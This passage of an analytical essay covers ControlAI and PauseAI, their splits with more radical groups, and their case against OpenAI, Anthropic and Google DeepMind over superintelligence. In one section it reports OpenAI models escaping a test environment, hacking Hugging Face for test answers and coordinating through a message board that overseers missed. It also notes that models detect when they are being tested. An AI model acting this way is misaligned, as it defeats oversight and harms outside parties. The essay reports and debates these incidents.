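The Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, connects the two organisations less visibly. It trains volunteers in the Direct Institutional Plan and built MicroCommit, a website for taking small actions on AI risk. Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* reports 140,000 messages sent to lawmakers "along with ControlAI", but doesn't separate the two groups' contributions. The same page lists the establishment of PauseAI Germany as a legal entity among Torchbearer's achievements, so the group has given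 practical help to a PauseAI chapter. This is a closer tie than a shared party, but not a formal alliance.

PauseAI UK apparently ran its best-known British campaign, an open letter published in August 2025, without ControlAI. In its newsletter, PauseAI named ControlAI as its partner for the book launch but mentioned no partner for the letter. The letter accused Google DeepMind of breaking the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. TIME had established that the company did not give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Sixty politicians from more than ten parties signed the letter. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a few months later, though this doesn't show that the letter caused the change.

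The comparison by lgonza also omits PauseAI UK's letter. With few paid staff, PauseAI UK persuaded 60 British politicians to criticise a named company over AI safety, in the same period as ControlAI's campaign and on nearly the same subject. Some of them may have signed because ControlAI had already briefed them, but the letter would still have been a closer comparison than a 40-year-old charity.

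In February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through King's Cross in London with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does. They walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI estimated that about 300 people took part and called the march the largest AI safety protest so far, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. PauseAI UK does not name ControlAI among the organisers, though individual ControlAI staff may have marched. Transformer had reported three months earlier that ControlAI does not organise demonstrations.

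The march brought together people who often disagree about which dangers of AI deserve attention. Da Rui and Fournes report that people who came because of present-day harms ended up supporting a pause at the closing assembly. They also worry that such coalitions could turn into a general protest against AI if the movement grows quickly. An Australian PauseAI organiser replied that about half of the people who join in Australia care much less about extinction than about other grievances.

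### Stop AI and the break with PauseAI US

PauseAI has twice had to separate itself from more confrontational activists. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so after its leaders refused to let them take illegal direct action. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Kirchner disappeared in November 2025 after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Fortune (2026) reported the following April that he was still missing. Stop AI said it had removed both founders in 2025 and remained committed to nonviolence.

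PauseAI tolerates some drastic tactics that it doesn't organise. When Reichstadter and two other men went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September 2025, PauseAI said it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to make such sacrifices. It rejects all violence. On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and disclosed that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. An organisation that lets anyone join its server can't easily prevent such connections. Da Rui and Fournes think an association with violence could be catastrophic for the movement.

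The second separation was from PauseAI US, which PauseAI had described as one of the national organisations in its network. Da Rui and Fournes insisted in mid-2026 that the two were distinct, with different leaders and approaches. A reader replying to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* objected that the public does not make this distinction, so each group's conduct affects the other's reputation. Apparently in early September, PauseAI told supporters by email that it disendorsed the current leadership of PauseAI US.

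PauseAI said it disendorsed PauseAI US for attacking people's character. PauseAI accepts criticism of harmful actions, but it regards attacks on character as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence and thinks a movement can't win by vilifying people it needs to persuade. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has argued that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, defend them, or be friends with people who have a stake in them. Elmore thinks polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that public confrontation also brings in donors and recruits. Elmore has also called for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. These are arguments for confrontation in general, and may not be a direct reply to the disendorsement.

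Many people who follow the movement agreed with the decision but disliked the reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name, but he did not endorse all of its reasons. Others objected that harmful actions are evidence of bad character, and that calling a harsh judgement a breach of nonviolence uses the word too broadly. Some asked why PauseAI would want to include AI companies in discussions at all. However, one PauseAI UK member recalled hesitating to join because Elmore's hostility seemed to represent the whole movement.

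PauseAI's rule is hard to apply to its own work. Its letter to Google DeepMind criticised an action, a broken promise, but anyone deciding whether to accept the company's next promise has to judge whether its leaders are trustworthy. One commenter suggested that organisations should document what companies do and leave judgments of character to individuals, which would preserve most of what PauseAI wants. ControlAI seems to have taken no public position on the break. It can be combative itself, though in print. According to Transformer, its explanation of the Direct Institutional Plan includes more than 500 words criticising Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety work.

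## ControlAI's opposition to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

ControlAI opposes the three companies because they are trying to build superintelligence, so behaving better in other ways would not end the dispute. It argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody can control it. The companies pursue it while admitting the danger, their voluntary commitments do not restrain them, and they lobby against laws that would. ControlAI concludes that governments must prohibit superintelligence. In 2026, the companies complicated this argument by asking for restraint themselves.

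### Whether anyone could control it

On its home page, ControlAI warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that "no method exists to contain or control such a system". Some of the best support for this comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* summarises an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as warning that alignment is not keeping pace with capabilities.

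ControlAI has cited an incident from the summer of 2026 as evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic "cannot control their AIs". *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a ControlAI post written with Andrea Miotti, described how OpenAI's models escaped a closed computing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. The models had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI did not notice for months.

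The main facts are sound. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that both companies had announced break-outs from test environments and unauthorised access to real computer systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the OpenAI incident almost as seriously as ControlAI did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he feared that a similar group of models could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Still, "cannot control" is too sweeping for systems that usually do what their users want. The incident is evidence that control sometimes fails at today's level of ability, and that a company may not notice for a long time.

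Bilge's argument about testing is stronger. Developers can't test an AI agent without running it, so an agent that can escape may do so during the test. Many of the models involved in the attack were still in training, according to a talk by OpenAI staff that Bilge cites. A check just before release would have come too late. Tests can also reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that a model has none, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

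Amodei replies that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also thinks researchers can learn far more about alignment from today's models than from those of 2023, so another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

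Amodei and ControlAI could agree that no reliable method of controlling stronger AI systems exists now. They disagree about whether companies should keep building those systems while they look for one. If companies might build an uncontrollable system before they find a method, ControlAI is right to want them to stop first. But a stop imposed too early would leave the problem unsolved if researchers can find the method only by studying systems close to that level.

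### What the companies say they are building

Bilge calls superintelligence "an explicit goal of OpenAI and other AI companies". This is true of OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Google DeepMind more often describes its goal as artificial general intelligence, and Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Both expect systems that surpass people in many fields, so ControlAI's reading of their goals is reasonable, but it is partly an interpretation.

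The charge that the companies admit the danger is easier to establish. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence letter on extinction risk in 2023. Some of their staff go further. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the companies of racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

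Some people doubt such warnings. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI might soon design its own successors, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post a "bait and switch" and said the company had shown only faster coding under human control, Futurism reported. The break-outs that summer weakened this objection, though they did not prove that extinction is likely.

Amodei considers powerful AI dangerous but argues that, since many organisations can build it, a careful one at the front can improve how all of them do it. It can publish safety techniques for others to copy and attract researchers who want to work responsibly. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for a company in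 the lead.

He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His examples are practices that rivals can adopt without stopping development, such as better safeguards or more public analysis of risk. They don't show that a careful leader could persuade a rival to give up a model it badly wanted to build. In ControlAI's view, the strategy fails anyway if nobody can control the resulting AI, because a careful developer would then cause the same disaster as a careless one.

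Amodei's other reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argue that a superintelligence would threaten the country hosting it as much as anyone else. This answers Amodei directly if control is impossible, but if control is only difficult, a government could reasonably prefer that an American company attempt it before a Chinese one.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

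ControlAI has objected to voluntary commitments since it was founded. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to have particular safeguards in place before its models passed particular levels of danger. ControlAI campaigned against such policies around Britain's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that autumn. It argued that the policies let companies keep scaling up their models under rules they had written themselves.

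The policies' defenders, including Hubinger, saw them as a way to agree in advance on when to stop, which a general call for a pause did not provide. A published threshold does at least give outsiders something to hold a company to, but the company can change it. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a central promise of its policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

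Bilge's August post makes a similar case against OpenAI, though some of its charges are stronger than others. The first is about the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than people and disbanded within a year. Bilge says OpenAI promised to spend "20% of its compute" on the team over four years. The promise was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would be a much smaller share of what it has now. But Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that computing power, so Bilge is right that OpenAI broke its promise.

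The second charge is less certain. Bilge cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models are too dangerous. OpenAI denied this, as Bilge notes. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had moved senior researchers to other teams, which could mean either that the work had lost its importance or that the company had reorganised it.

Third, OpenAI had said that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models. Bilge points out that OpenAI's own framework requires it to halt development at that level. But the framework requires the halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, which is roughly what the framework was meant to achieve.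 Bilge gives the company little credit for this, writing that it "can't afford not to" pause.

The companies' best answer to critics who call every commitment worthless is that they have sometimes delayed their own work. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. But the companies themselves chose when such delays began and how long they lasted. In her endorsement on ControlAI's home page, Mary Robinson argues more generally that the risks "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations". PauseAI UK's letter about Google DeepMind's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned another promise that outsiders could publicise but not enforce.

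### Lobbying, and the charge of regulatory capture

The accusation that the companies lobby against binding law fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since become a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws on AI.

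After winning amendments to SB 1047, Anthropic told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It supported the weaker SB 53, which became law in 2025 and requires frontier companies to publish their safety practices. It has also given $20 million to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI regulation. ControlAI can still object that Anthropic prefers laws it could easily accept. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised the company's plan to begin with transparency and add stricter rules later. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light law, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years.

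David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, makes the opposite accusation. He has long claimed that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture, using fear to obtain rules that favour it. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had applied the term to Amodei's November proposals. He had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

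Sacks and ControlAI could both be partly right about Anthropic, since a leading company can support rules that burden its smaller rivals while resisting any that would stop its own work. Futurism argued that a slowdown now would cement Anthropic's dominance. There is less reason to suspect a ban on superintelligence of favoring the leader, because the leader would also lose its largest potential gain. The ban could still preserve the leader's position in every market for less capable AI.

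### The quarrel with Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which the Direct Institutional Plan criticises at length, has old ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and now works for Anthropic. The plan depends on telling lawmakers plainly about extinction and asking for a ban, so the underlying problem is probably that the largest funder of AI safety has favoured research and quiet influence over open opposition to the companies.

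Open Philanthropy explained the OpenAI grant as a chance to influence the company's approach to safety and governance, and disclosed the personal connections when it announced the grant. Its reasoning was close to Amodei's argument for a careful developer, that if somebody is going to build the technology, people worried about it should be involved in building it. Open Philanthropy has also funded much of the technical and policy research that outside critics now rely on. The grant gave Open Philanthropy a place on OpenAI's board for a few years, but in that time OpenAI became a leader in the race that ControlAI wants to stop.

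### When the companies asked for restraint

According to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, Anthropic wrote in its June post that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Many news outlets treated this as a call for a global pause. Alfour objected that the coverage went beyond what the company had written, and the wording supports him, because a company can want the option to pause without wanting to pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine. He also thought a pause was "literally impossible", which, if true, would be as much of a problem for ControlAI as for Anthropic.

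The employees' letter of July was similar. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In the letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, they warn that AI could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The second point supports ControlAI's view that companies can't be expected to restrain themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that asking only for preparations was a strength because it let more people sign. Signing the letter therefore doesn't imply support for a ban, or even for slowing down now.

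Amodei moved beyond preparation in September. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, though he did not mean that they should stop training. His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments.
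- Governments would seek coordination with China and other authoritarian states.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduced Altman's reply, in which he promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. The political scientist Dave Karpf welcomed Amodei's concern but not his remedy. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

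Eleven days after Amodei's essay, Miotti (2026) repeated ControlAI's demand in a TIME article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He urged governments, which alone could impose a ban, to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot", a phrase ControlAI had used for the attack on Hugging Face. The companies' new attitude had evidently not softened his position.

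In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. It would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next. This limit is the closest any of the companies has come to the criminal ban on automated AI research in ControlAI's bill, though Amodei would only make companies wait. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

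Altman and Brockman's proposal, published the same day, sounds closer to a ban. They want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each increase. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also reports their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. ControlAI could accept that statement if it is taken literally, but it is hard to decide when control is at risk. OpenAI suggests measuring how well a model predicts text, whereas ControlAI defines superintelligence largely by its power over people and states. A model could become good at hacking or manipulation without its text prediction score showing it.

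Unlike ControlAI's bill, all of these proposals would let a company build superintelligence once somebody judged the safeguards adequate. ControlAI is therefore unlikely to accept either November plan as a substitute for a ban, though it could support parts of both as steps toward one. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

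Other critics found Amodei's November plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported warnings from safety experts that it would allow dangerous progress to continue. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have proposed permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development until federal safeguards exist. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that systems already in use have the traits their bill would outlaw. Any ban defined by dangerous abilities, including ControlAI's, faces this problem, and a definition narrow enough to exclude current models may take effect too late.

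The AI Futures Project, a research group, takes a middle position. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, on the grounds that people can slow it down but cannot prevent it. If that is right, ControlAI's proposed ban would also only delay superintelligence, and the ban's value would depend on how people used the time.

The companies' actions are the better test of their sincerity. Six of them signed a White House accord in October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his evaluators. Yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, so the acceleration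 does not strictly break a promise, but it does support ControlAI's suspicion that pacing and racing can look much the same to outsiders.

### Dealings with the companies

ControlAI's case is most detailed against OpenAI, where it can cite a named goal, a lapsed promise and the Hugging Face attack. Against Anthropic, it can cite the company's own warnings. Miotti's leading example of AI as a threat in itself, in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system. Much less of ControlAI's criticism is specific to Google DeepMind, which it mostly mentions as one of the companies in the race.

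Direct exchanges between ControlAI and any of the three companies are hard to find. The companies' leaders tend to respond to the idea of a pause in general or to better-known critics. Amodei, for instance, responds to FLI's 2023 letter in his September essay, writing that a pause made "little sense" at the time. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed FLI and its president, seeking documents about any involvement by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. FLI called the subpoenas retaliation for its campaigning, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics.
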